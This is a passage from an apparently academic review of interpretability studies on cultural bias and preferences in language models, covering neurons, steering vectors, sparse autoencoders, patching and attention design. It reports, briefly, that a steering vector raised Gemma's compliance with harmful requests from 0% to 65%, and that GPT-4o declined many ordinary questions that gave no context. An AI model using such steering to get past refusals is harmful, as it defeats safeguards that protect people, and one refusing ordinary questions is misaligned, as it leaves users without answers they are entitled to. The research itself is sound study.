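| Model | Bias, intact | Bias, entropy selection | Bias, gap score | Knowledge, intact | Knowledge, gap score |
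|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Removing the neurons selected by the gap score reduced bias by 22% to 85%, while removing those selected by entropy reduced it by 1% to 20%. A neuron's activity on a kind of text is evidently a poor predictor of how much it affects the model's choices.

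Llama's 85% reduction in bias could mean that a limited set of neurons produces the bias, or that removing those neurons damaged the model. A model that picked among the three options at random would name the stereotyped person in half of the answers that named anyone, so its bias score would be zero. Llama's loss of 10 percentage points on general knowledge makes damage a serious possibility. The main comparison was between the two methods of selecting neurons, so it doesn't show what removing an equal number of random neurons would do. Olmo's smaller reduction of 26% is easier to interpret, since its general knowledge score barely fell.

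Most of the neurons were near the output, and many of Llama's were in its top two layers. A neuron there could widen the gap just by promoting the word "women" in any context, which is the problem Alam raised about bias heads. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the test questions had a different format from the sentences with a missing word.

Many of the neurons were selected for more than one kind of bias. Gamboa and colleagues compared the top 500 neurons for each kind and found that the nationality set shared, on average, 38% of its neurons with the set for another kind of bias in Llama, 40% in Olmo and 60% in Gemma. Sets for different languages overlapped less. English and Chinese shared 31% in Llama, while Chinese and Filipino shared only 7% in Olmo. But the Filipino sentences used to select neurons covered only gender and sexuality, so the low overlap may partly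 reflect the narrower range of topics.

Because the bias score combines all seven kinds of bias, it doesn't show how much the models' treatment of nationality changed. Among studies of neurons, Floro and Benedetto's exploratory test of MLP neurons that favour the related identity still comes closer to testing a cultural preference. The gap score would suit questions with no wrong answer, such as whether people usually eat eggs or porridge for breakfast. Researchers could remove the neurons that most widen the gap between the two answers. If this changed the model's choice but the model could still match each breakfast to its country, those neurons would be much better candidates for the source of a preference than any culture neurons found so far.

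## Directions and features shared by many neurons

A preference spread over thousands of neurons can still depend on a single direction in the residual stream if those neurons all write to it. Researchers have found directions that change which country a model's answers fit, and one that controls which of two tasks a model chooses. Both results show what evidence for a direction behind a preference between cultural identities would look like, though neither concerns such a preference.

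### How many neurons write to one direction

Let $\hat d$ be a vector of length 1. The final state of the stream, $r$, is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the heads and neurons add, so its value along $\hat d$ is also a sum:

$$\hat d\cdot r=\hat d\cdot e+\sum_h \hat d\cdot o_h+\sum_j n_j\,(\hat d\cdot w_j)$$

Suppose 3,000 neurons each add 0.002 to the residual stream's component along $\hat d$, for a total of 6, and each unit of that component raises the log-odds of the British option over the Ethiopian one by 0.5. Together the neurons raise the log-odds by 3.0. Removing 100 of them reduces this increase by only 0.1, whereas removing the component along $\hat d$ eliminates it.

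Researchers often find a direction by comparing two sets of prompts, $D^+$ and $D^-$, that differ in the property of interest. If $h(x)$ is the state of the stream at some layer for prompt $x$, the difference-of-means vector is

$$v=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h(x)$$

To steer the model, they add a multiple of this vector to the stream. In directional ablation, they instead project the direction out, which means subtracting the part of the state that lies along it:

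$$h'_{\text{steered}}=h+\alpha v,\qquad h'_{\text{ablated}}=h-(\hat d\cdot h)\,\hat d,\qquad \hat d=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Steering adds the same amount of a direction on every prompt, while ablation removes whatever amount the prompt produced. So steering shows whether the direction can change an answer, and ablation shows whether the answer depends on it.

Both methods depend on the choice of prompts. If every prompt in $D^+$ contains the sentence "I live in Turkey" and no prompt in $D^-$ mentions a place, then $v$ includes the effect of having a first sentence about the user as well as the effect of Turkey. Projection sets the value along $\hat d$ to zero, which, as with zero ablation, may lie outside the normal range.

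### What a sparse autoencoder does

A difference of means needs a property chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large set of directions, called features, from a model's activations without being told what to look for. It converts an activation vector $a$ into a list of feature values $f$, then tries to rebuild the original from them:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}a+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

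ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$. The first term trains the network to rebuild the activations accurately, and the second keeps the feature values small, pushing most of them to exactly zero on any given input. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for one feature.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders because of a premise called superposition, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and that each neuron therefore takes part in several. Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, cite this as their reason for avoiding culture neurons, which may respond to unrelated words as well as to a culture.

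Suppose a model has four neurons, and the concept "Chinese" corresponds to the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), "festival" to (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and "Lakota" to (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). A sentence about a Chinese festival has a value of 4 for "Chinese", 2 for "festival" and 0 for "Lakota", which gives the activations (3, 3, 1, 1). All four neurons are active even though only two of the concepts are present. The table shows the effect of removing one neuron or one direction.

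| Intervention | Neurons | Chinese | Festival | Lakota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Set the first neuron to zero | (0, 3, 1, 1) | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Project out "Chinese" | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Removing the neuron weakens "Chinese" by 38% and "festival" by 75%, and also changes "Lakota", which is unrelated to the sentence. Projecting out the direction removes "Chinese" without changing the other two.

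The example is simpler than a real model because its directions are perpendicular. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, and a typical sparse autoencoder for it has about 32,000 features. Their directions can't all be perpendicular, so removing one also removes part of others.

A small number of active features is also weak evidence that the model works with a small number of parts, because the autoencoder is trained to use few features at a time. The L1 penalty in Floro and Benedetto's search for binding heads similarly favored selecting few heads. As Zou and colleagues acknowledge, a single cultural concept can split into several features in a larger autoencoder, so the count depends partly on the autoencoder's size. The autoencoder also reconstructs the activations imperfectly and may lose some cultural information.

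### Naming a country and implying it

GPT-4o answers orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green, the usual colour in Japan, when asked about pumpkins in Japan. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) measured this gap between answers to questions that name a culture and answers to questions that only imply it through their language.

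Most of their questions offered an American answer and one from another country. For example, one asked whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". They compared English questions that began with a sentence such as "I live in Russia" with translated questions that named no country. Across seven models and four languages other than English, naming the country increased the share of local answers by 7 to 68 percentage points. The smallest increase was for GPT-4o on Turkey, and the largest was for Aya 8B, a model designed for many languages, on Bangladesh. Part of GPT-4o's gap arose because it declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when they had no context.

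When the researchers put just one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or currency, instead of a full sentence about the user, the gap for Aya in Bengali still fell from 68 points to 28. The models could evidently produce many of the local answers but did not do so when the language of the question was the only cue.

The researchers then computed difference-of-means vectors in Gemma-2-9B from prompts with and without a named country. Steering the model by adding a vector between about layers 19 and 28 of its 42 increased the share of local answers. The table shows this share for prompts without a named country, with and without steering, and for prompts that named one. The "shared" vector is an average over every country except the one being tested.

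| Country | No steering | Shared vector | Country's own vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.8% | 69.2% | 78.9% | 89.4% |
| France | 54.7% | 58.6% | 64.8% | 88.4% |
| Russia | 53.2% | 69.0% | 75.5% | 87.7% |
| Turkey | 55.9% | 68.0% | 70.4% | 91.9% |
| United States | 52.4% | 61.0% | 69.5% | 88.3% |

One vector at one layer recovers between 30% and 65% of the effect of naming the country. This is good evidence that a direction can carry much of the information about which country to answer for.

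The first column gives less support to the idea of an American default. Asked in English with no country named, Gemma chose the American option only 52.4% of the time. *The Culture Within* found something similar in a later Gemma model, which assumed an American setting when it wrote advice but did not favour English-speaking countries when shown both customs. The 52.4% could also reflect a habit of choosing by position. Veselovsky and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that always picked the first would score exactly 50%.

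The shared vector may make the model pay more attention to the user's location, wherever that is. It could also simply steer the model away from American answers, since it was built from Russia, Turkey, France and Bangladesh, and one option was always American. That explanation is less likely because the same vector made Gemma choose the American option more often in English, and there was a similar improvement when each option came from a different country.

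Vectors also transferred between languages and tasks. Vectors computed from English prompts worked on questions in other languages, and subtracting them made the answers more American. A vector computed only from questions about names raised the share of local answers about cities from 46.6% to 89.6%, which was 81% of the increase produced by naming the country. However, the two tasks are similar, since both require the model to recognise which of two proper nouns belongs to a place. On more varied cultural questions, the vector produced only 39% of the increase from naming the country. On CulturalBench, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 79.8%, a small gain given an uncertainty of about 4 points on each figure.

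Steering also lowered accuracy on tests that were not designed to measure culture, by 2 to 4 points on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and by 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The largest drops seemed to be on topics such as superstitions and stereotypes, where the answer can depend on culture.

### Patching between two prompts

In a preprint, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to find where the choice of country takes effect. Gemma-2-9B chose Sergey when given a Russian prompt and George when given an English one. They copied the model's state at the last token of the Russian prompt into the English prompt. The Russian prompt labelled its options A and B, while the English prompt used 1 and 2.

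Because the labels differed, the researchers could tell what the patch had carried over. An answer of "B" meant it had copied a finished answer, while "2" meant it had carried over the choice of a Russian name, which the model then found among the English prompt's options.

Patching early layers changed little, because later layers read the English context again and overwrote the patched information. Patching late layers produced "B". Patching the layers in between made the model more likely to answer "2", with an effect that peaked at layer 23 and disappeared by layer 30. When the copied prompt named the country instead of implying it through language, the peak was higher but occurred at the same layer.

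This patch localises the choice of country to a stretch of layers at one token, but not to a few heads or neurons. The state at layer 23 contains contributions from every earlier layer, so a thousand neurons could have produced it. The patch also copied the whole state, so it doesn't show that a single direction within it was responsible.

### Removing ten features

Zou and colleagues made a more specific intervention in Gemma-2-9B. They collected questions about 14 cultures from value surveys and tests of everyday knowledge, then scored each feature in two ways. If $\mu_C$ is a feature's average value on prompts that name culture $C$, $\gamma_C$ its average for the other cultures, and $\mu_0$ its average when the same questions name no culture, the scores are

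$$\nu_C=\mu_C-\gamma_C,\qquad \Delta_C=\mu_C-\mu_0$$

A feature with high scores on both is more active for China than for other countries, and becomes active because the prompt mentions China.

The researchers compared direct questions with fill-in-the-blank sentences to check that the features did not just respond to the wording. In early layers, prompts about different cultures in the same format shared more of their top features than prompts about the same culture in different formats. This reversed from about layer 19. In the final layers, prompts about the same culture shared about 25% of their top five features across formats, compared with less than 10% for prompts about different cultures.

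The researchers then removed the top features from one layer at a time and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about culture. Removing ten features at layer 23 reduced accuracy from about 0.57 to 0.31, while removing ten random features had little effect at any layer. If the questions all have four options, like the example given, guessing would score 0.25, so the ten features account for about four-fifths of the model's above-chance accuracy. Yamamoto and colleagues removed thousands of neurons from other models to produce comparable losses, so cultural knowledge looks far more localised in features than in neurons.

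Removing ten random features is a weaker control than it appears, because nearly all the features in a sparse autoencoder are at zero on any given prompt, so removing ten at random changes almost nothing. A better control would remove ten features that are as active as the cultural ones but respond to something else. Testing the model on general questions would also show whether the damage was specific to culture.

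The drop may also not reflect a loss of knowledge, because the selection favours features that become active when the prompt names a country. Suppose a model has to choose the most famous sport in the UK, and the other options are sports from other countries. If it no longer detects that the question is about the UK, it can only guess, even if its knowledge of British sport is intact. Yamamoto and colleagues found that without a control for country names, their search selected neurons whose removal made some models unable to find a country in a passage. Zou and colleagues' ten features could have a similar role.

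Results from another model fit this explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zou and colleagues find that layer 4 of 32 is the most sensitive, which is early for retrieving a fact but plausible for recognising a country's name. In Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, the sensitive layers are 22 to 26, a range that includes the peak of the patching effect in Veselovsky and colleagues' preprint. Because the two methods are quite different, their agreement makes it more likely that Gemma selects which country to answer for at around that depth.

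Zou and colleagues also improved answers by adding the directions of features associated with the right answer and subtracting those associated with wrong ones, using 50 labelled examples for each culture. This steering raised average accuracy across the eight cultures with separate results from 53% to 62% in Gemma and from 60% to 65% in Llama. Adding cues about the culture to the prompt instead gave 59% and 65%, so steering clearly beat prompting only in Gemma. Each question has a correct answer for a named country, so these results measure cultural knowledge rather than preference.

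### Steering towards rarer details

Multiple-choice tests don't show whether features also shape what a model writes. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with creative writing in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They used 4,334 statements about 22 countries and measured how informative each feature's value was about the country. A feature for olives and olive oil responded to statements about Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and one for tea responded to 18 of the 22 countries. Other features were more specific, such as one for Japanese government. They averaged the values of the most informative features for each country, subtracted the average for other countries, and used the autoencoder to turn the result into a steering vector.

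Khanuja and colleagues selected far more features than Zou and colleagues' ten. It took 11,961 to cover a tenth of the total information about country. That total counts overlapping information more than once, so 11,961 exaggerates how many features are needed to identify a country. But the result shows that information about countries is widely spread even among features, although a model may use only a few of them for a particular answer.

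When prompts named no country, 33.1% of Gemma-2-9B's texts were closest to the American pattern of features and 26.9% to the British one. This supports an English-speaking default in free writing, whereas Veselovsky and colleagues found a near-even split in forced choices. However, the prompts were in English, and even a text without any local detail is matched to some country.

Two language models compared texts generated with the steering vectors to texts generated from prompts that named the user's country. They judged the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. The steered text contained rarer cultural details in 53% of comparisons and more common ones in 17%. Combining steering with a named country won 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity against naming the country alone.

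Steering may have done well partly because of how the researchers set its strength. For each country, they chose the smallest strength at which the steered texts stayed fluent and outscored texts from prompts that named the country. Unless they used separate prompts to choose the strength, the comparison is biased towards steering.

The effect also varied between countries. Steering towards Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost 3, but steering towards Egypt won 5 and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost 5. The Egyptian vector apparently adds suitable details when the prompt names the country, but doesn't reliably make the model write about Egypt on its own. So one vector can affect the setting and the amount of detail to different degrees. Neither effect is a preference between identities, since a story can contain rarer Thai details without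 the model favouring Thai people or customs.

### Related cultures in the same representations

If two cultures share features, a direction found for one will partly affect the other. Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, used a method called Culturescope to look for such overlap in Llama-3.1-8B, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The method makes a model describe its own internal state. First the model answers a cultural question, for example about the most popular holiday destination in Greece. The researchers then copy the state from its answer into a second prompt, which leads the model to list related cultural concepts. They keep the concepts most relevant to the original question, which in the Greek example included Crete, Rhodes and Istanbul. As a check, they replaced the copied state with random noise, and the resulting concepts were less than half as similar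 to the question.

They next measured how distinctive each concept $k$ is for culture $y$. If it appears $g$ times and would appear $E$ times if it were unrelated to culture, its score is

$$X_{k,y}=\frac{\max(0,\,g-E)^2}{E}$$

The flattening score from one culture to another adds up the first culture's scores for all concepts that are also distinctive of the second. Suppose a concept is expected to appear 4 times for each culture, but appears 12 times for China and 5 times for South Korea. It adds 16 to the score from China to South Korea, but only 0.25 to the score from South Korea to China. The score is therefore largest when concepts strongly associated with the first culture are also associated, even weakly, with the second.

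High scores mostly linked neighbours, such as China with South Korea and Iran with Azerbaijan. The links to the United States and the United Kingdom were fairly weak, since the score gives little weight to concepts that appear for every culture. But neighbours also share many real customs, so a high score could mean either that the model confuses South Korea with China or that it correctly associates both with chopsticks.

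Yu and colleagues looked for evidence of Western dominance using multiple-choice questions whose wrong options were correct for other countries. In one version, one wrong option came from a "high-resource" culture, whose main language has a lot of text available. Llama chose that option 19% of the time and each of the other wrong options 18% of the time on average. The figures were 18% and 16% for Aya, and 20% and 16% for Qwen. When the models were wrong, their attention at the final token also leaned towards the options that Western dominance would predict.

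These differences are small, and "Western" describes them only loosely. The high-resource group consists of Algeria, China, Iran, Mexico, Spain, the UK and the US, so if a model often confused Assam with China, that would count as evidence of Western dominance.

Yu and colleagues conclude that cultures with little training data are less prone to this bias, probably because the models have learned too little about them to confuse them with others. The results for Llama and Aya fit this conclusion, since the difference between the biased option and the others was not statistically significant for these cultures. In Qwen the difference was significant, at 21% compared with 17%. Every question named a country and had a correct answer, so the errors reflect missing or confused knowledge. Either could contribute to a preference, for instance if a model avoids options it can't identify, but the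 study doesn't test for preferences.

### A direction that controls choices between tasks

The clearest evidence that one direction can control a preference comes from a study that did not test preferences between cultural identities. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to choose which of two tasks to do, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story.

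They fitted a utility to each of 6,000 tasks, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes, and trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the residual stream. The probe's weights define what they call the preference vector. On new tasks, the predicted and actual utilities correlated at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. A probe trained on the output of a separate model that read only the task's content did worse.

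The vector also tracked changes in the model's preferences. When a prompt described the model as loving or hating cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed with the model's choices (correlation about 0.95). In Gemma, completed harmful tasks normally scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones, but 1.15 higher when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. The tasks themselves didn't change, so the scores can't have depended only on their content.

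To test whether the vector controls Gemma's choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. With a vector 6% as long as the average state of the stream, the model chose the favoured task about 99% of the time, and with the signs reversed it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random vector of the same length had no effect. The researchers changed how the model represented the options, not the answer, so a simple push towards one answer letter can't explain the result.

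Steering only one of the tasks had a weaker effect. When the model chose between two harmless tasks, lowering one task's value could stop the model from ever choosing it, but raising the value made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that this is because most harmless tasks already have values close to the maximum.

The direction affects more than choices between tasks. Adding it throughout a prompt raised the rate at which Gemma carried out harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made the model refuse some harmless ones. The probe also gave true statements higher scores than false ones. The direction seems to track something broad, such as how far the model treats something as acceptable or favourable in context. The model could use such a direction to make a cultural choice after other components had identified which person had the tie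 to Feng Shui, but the study did not test this.

### Why steering can succeed where removal fails

As with edits to single components, controlling a model's choice through a direction doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction. Gilg and colleagues claim only that such a direction exists. They found several perpendicular probes that each tracked preferences on familiar tasks, so projecting out one would leave the information available from others.

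Suppose a model stores the same preference along two perpendicular directions, with a value of 3 on each, and chooses task A whenever the sum is positive. Two probes could each read a different direction and predict every choice equally well. Subtracting 10 from the first value makes the sum −4 and reverses the choice, but setting it to zero leaves a sum of 3, so the model still chooses A. An experimenter who counted only choices would find that steering along the first direction completely controlled them and that removing it had no effect.

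The same pattern can arise without a second full copy. If the first coordinate is normally 0.1 and the second is 5.9, a large push along the first still reverses the choice, while removing it barely changes the preference. Measuring the margin would help distinguish the two cases, since removing the first coordinate halves the margin when the second is a full copy but lowers it by less than 2% in this example. Removing both coordinates would eliminate the preference in either case.

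Other results suggest that the direction isn't unique or fixed. When Gilg and colleagues retrained the probe without one source of tasks, the new direction's cosine similarity to the original ranged from 0.71 to 0.96, where 1 means identical. Probes trained separately for seven personas had an average similarity of only 0.09, yet each still predicted the other personas' preferences better than the similarity of those preferences would suggest. Probes with very different weights can read the same information, as the researchers point out and the two-coordinate model illustrates.

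Qwen's probe was more accurate than Gemma's, but steering along its direction had no comparable effect, so a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the model uses the direction it finds. Qwen may not use that direction, or steering may require intervening at several layers at once. Qwen-3.5-122B also sends each token through only some of its MLP units, which could make it respond differently to a vector added at a single layer.

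The method would be easy to adapt to the festival question. Researchers could compute a vector from prompts in which the model favours one of two cultural identities, add it to the tokens for one presenter, and subtract it from those for the other. They would then project the vector out at every layer, measure how much of the natural margin remained, and check that the model could still identify which person had the closer tie to Feng Shui.

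## What comparison across model families adds

If a few attention heads matter for one model's preferences between cultural identities, that could be an accident of its training. Finding the same result in models from other developers makes an accident less likely. But results can match across models in several senses, and some have much better evidence than others.

### What can recur between models

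Two models may use the same kind of component for a task, such as attention heads rather than MLP neurons, do the work at the same relative depth, such as a third of the way through the network, or carry out the same computation, such as matching an identity to a cultural item. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, Mistral and Llama could both match Feng Shui to the Chinese presenter even if one used two heads and the other used fifty.

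Head numbers can't be used to tell whether two separately trained models share a mechanism. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so renumbering them would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Which head learns which job depends largely on the random starting weights. The numbers of the binding heads, such as head 16 of layer 8 in Mistral-7B and head 17 of layer 8 in Llama, therefore can't be meaningfully compared. The numbers do match between the base and instruct versions of one model, because the instruct version starts from the base version's weights, so Floro and Benedetto could test the same heads in both.

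Researchers can compare model families by what their heads attend to, how deep those heads are, and how much of a behaviour disappears under the same intervention. The clearest agreement on depth comes from *The Culture Within*, where the band of layers that reads a stated norm lies between three-eighths and halfway through the network in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

A separate analysis also found a similar depth across three families. The researchers trained probes to predict, from the model's state just before it answered, whether it would resist a false norm. Naming the country began to improve these predictions at layers 10 to 14 of 32 in Llama, 18 to 22 of 48 in Gemma and 28 to 34 of 64 in Qwen-3.5-27B, all between 31% and 53% of the way through. However, the computation is concentrated in far fewer components in Llama than in Gemma.

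### Naming gods in eighteen models

The broadest comparison is about cultural knowledge, not preference. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, tested 18 open models from eight families, with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters. They took 27 roles from an index of folk-tale motifs and listed who or what fills each role in ten traditions. For example, death personified is Thanatos in Greek mythology and Kalma in Finnish mythology.

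To find where the culture affects the answer, they used activation patching, copying the model's state at the last position of a prompt about one culture into a prompt about another, one layer at a time. For example, after copying the state from a Greek prompt into a Finnish one, they checked whether the model now scored the start of "Thanatos" above the start of "Kalma". They did this at every fourth layer for five roles and four pairs of cultures, which gives 20 comparisons per layer. The preference-flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the copied culture's name scored higher.

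The rate stayed near its starting level through the first third of the network, rose through the middle and peaked in the last quarter. The median peak rate was 0.75 (15 of the 20 comparisons), and the median peak depth was 0.89, where 1 is the end of the network. Peak depth ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 in the Llama 3 and Yi 1.5 models, 0.88 to 1.00 in Gemma 4, 0.85 to 1.00 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 to 0.95 in Qwen 3.6, and 0.78 to 0.86 in Phi 4. It was 0.87 in the single OLMo model and 0.75 in the single Aya model. Peak depth varied about as much within families as between them.

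One of these values, the one for Qwen-3.6-27B, came from a logit lens instead of patching. Patching had no measurable effect on this model because it was about to begin every answer with the word "Here". Chelombitko and colleagues therefore used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its intermediate states, on a prompt without the chat format.

The late peak is weaker evidence about location than it appears. At the final layer, the model chooses the next token using only the state at the last position, so copying that state reproduces the other prompt's answer. The rate would therefore be high near the end whichever layers determined the culture. Six of the 18 models peak at a depth of exactly 1.00. The rate starts to rise in the middle layers, which is more informative about location. The exact position of a peak is also partly due to chance, because a single comparison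 changes the rate by 0.05.

Chelombitko and colleagues also claim that models encode a culture earlier than they use it. They gave the models sentences that contained a name and its role but not the culture, and trained probes to identify the culture from the models' internal states. Probe accuracy at the best layer averaged 79% across the models, compared with 60% for a classifier that saw only the letters of the name. The logit lens did not rank the correct name first for even 5% of questions until the last 12% of layers. The models were right 26% of the time on average when they had to write the name themselves, and 67% of the time when they picked it from ten names with the same role.

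But the probe has to identify "Finnish" from "Kalma", while the model has to produce "Kalma" from "Finnish" to answer the question. Recognising a name is easier than recalling it, so some of the gap would exist even if the model used everything it had encoded. The probes were also most accurate at different depths across families, in early layers in Gemma, middle layers in Yi, and late layers in Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. The general claim that models encode culture early therefore has less support than the claim that the name appears late.

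### How a late peak fits with heads in the middle

The binding heads are between 20% and 38% of the way through their networks, far earlier than the patching peaks. The two results are compatible because the researchers intervened at different token positions. Floro and Benedetto blocked attention from the words for a person to the words for an item, while Chelombitko and colleagues replaced the state at the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

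Suppose a head in layer 9 of a 32-layer model links "the Hindu person" to "Holi", a head in layer 20 copies the result to the last position, and the remaining layers turn it into an answer. Blocking the link in layer 9 would weaken the preference. Patching the last position at layer 9 would do nothing, because the head in layer 20 would still copy the original result there. Patching the last position after layer 20 would change the answer. An experimenter who blocked links would therefore place the computation early, and one who patched the last position would place it late, though both would be right about what they measured.

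The mythology patch also can't separate choosing a culture from choosing a name, because a change in either would count as a flip. In Gemma-2-9B, where Veselovsky and colleagues did separate the two, the choice of country transferred best just over halfway through the network. So a good deal of the late peak probably comes from producing the name, but that is no reason to doubt that heads in the middle layers match people to items.

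### A shared attention design

Agreement between families means less if the models share a design that could produce it. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Qwen2.5 models with three models from Pythia, an older family, on a name-tracking task. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a mango to someone, and the model should name "Mary" as the recipient. In every Qwen2.5 model, removing one head eliminated at least 80% of the preference for the right name. In the Pythia models, reaching that threshold required removing two to five heads.

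Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention. In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own keys and values, and its own queries, which it compares with the keys to decide how much to attend to each position. In grouped-query attention, several heads have separate queries but share keys and values, which saves memory. If a layer has $h$ query heads and $n_{kv}$ sets of keys and values, head $i$ computes

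$$\text{Attn}_i=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_iK_{g}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{g},\qquad g=\lfloor i/r\rfloor,\quad r=\frac{h}{n_{kv}}$$

where $d$ is the length of a query vector and heads are numbered from 0. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and four shared sets in each layer, so seven heads depend on each set.

Other tasks showed the same contrast. Disrupting the ability to continue a repeated sequence took 22 and 28 removals in the two larger Pythia models, but two to six in Qwen2.5. Disrupting recall of facts that every model in the family knew took 50 to 135 removals in Pythia. For Qwen2.5, Venkatesh's table gives one removal, but the paper's text gives eight for the smallest model.

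These counts may exaggerate the difference. Venkatesh's description suggests that the ablations zeroed values, which grouped heads share. If so, one removal disabled seven heads in Qwen2.5-7B but only one in Pythia. Also, in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical component for both name-tracking and factual recall was in the first layer, where damage could disrupt almost any task. Removing a random head from a middle layer did no harm, but that control doesn't test whether the first-layer component is specific to tracking names. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data and tokenisers, so only otherwise identical models could isolate the effect of attention design.

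The cultural studies can't settle the question either, because their main models all use grouped-query attention. Mistral-7B, Nemo and Llama-3.1-8B each have 32 query heads and eight shared sets of keys and values per layer, and Gemma-2-9B has 16 query heads and eight sets. The studies agree that two or three heads matter for cultural binding, but that agreement could partly reflect the models' common design.

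There are reasons to doubt that grouped-query attention is the main explanation for binding relying on a few heads. Floro and Benedetto blocked links in individual query heads and left the shared keys and values available to the others, so they did not count a whole group as one head. Mistral-7B and Nemo have the same numbers of query heads and shared key-value sets, yet the knockout removed nearly twice as large a share of the pairing effect in Mistral-7B as in Nemo. Floro and Benedetto also cite Davies and colleagues (2023), who studied LLaMA-13B, which uses standard attention. They found that the model keeps track of which value in a prompt belongs to which variable using nine heads and one MLP block, out of 1,640 components. The nine heads were at a similar relative depth to the binding heads. So a model can rely on a few heads for binding without grouped-query attention.

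A more direct test would repeat the search for binding heads in Llama-2-7B, which has standard attention, and Llama-3-8B, which does not. The two models were trained on different data, but they have the same developer and are close in size. Researchers could also block the identity–item link in all the heads in a binding head's key-sharing group (four in Llama-3.1-8B, two in Gemma-2-9B). If the effect grew sharply, the original search had probably found only one of several heads that work together.

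### The studies side by side

The table covers studies that removed or blocked components and reported how much of a behaviour disappeared. The percentages have different denominators, so they can be compared only within a study.

| Study | Model | Components | Share removed | Measure | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floro and Benedetto | Mistral-7B | 3 heads, one link | 23% | Pairing effect | Random heads; link from the unrelated person |
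| | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 heads, one link | 16% | Same | Same |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 3 heads, one link | 13% | Same | Same |
| | Nemo-12B | 2 heads, one link | 12% | Same | Same |
| *The Culture Within* | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 heads, link to the norm | 71% | Gain in resistance from blocking a false norm everywhere | Random heads in the band |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 8 heads, link to the norm | 18% | Same | Same |
| Yamamoto and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 4,268 neurons | 80% | Above-chance accuracy on cultural questions | Ten random sets of neurons |
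| | Five other models | 7,340 to 14,273 neurons | 59% to 74% | Same | Same |
| Islam and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 heads | 5% beyond random | Stereotype rating | Random heads |
| | Four other models | 12 heads | 13% to 21% beyond random | Same | Same |
| Han and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Top-ranked heads | 49% in direct answers, 40% in step-by-step ones | Unfairness between social groups, not cultures | Random heads |

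Llama-3.1-8B appears in every study, and the share of the effect removed in that model ranges from 5% to 80%. In the binding and neuron studies, the model families differ by at most a factor of two. How concentrated an effect looks therefore depends at least as much on the behaviour and the intervention as on the family. In Llama, eight heads account for most of a stated norm and two heads account for a sixth of the pairing effect, so "Llama localises culture" is too broad a conclusion.

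Studies of Llama-3.1-8B also found effects in different layers. The binding heads are in layers 7 and 8, and the norm-reading heads are in layers 12 to 15. Yamamoto and colleagues found culture neurons mainly in shallow to middle MLP blocks. Zou and colleagues found that layer 4 was the most sensitive to removing cultural features, and Resck and colleagues found that the influence of the prompt's language appeared around layers 22 to 25. The effect of the mythology patch peaked at a relative depth of 0.86.

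These layers could form a single sequence in which the model recognises a country, matches it to items in the prompt, applies any stated norm and then writes an answer, but nobody has followed one prompt through all those steps. The evidence does rule out a single place in Llama that handles everything cultural. In *The Culture Within*, blocking the norm outside its band of layers had much less effect, so the layers with the binding heads contribute little to reading norms. Blocking both sets of heads on both tasks would show whether they overlap.

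### How many independent families there are

Suppose researchers draw $n$ families independently and at random, and every one shows an effect. The largest share of all families that could lack the effect, at 95% confidence, is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

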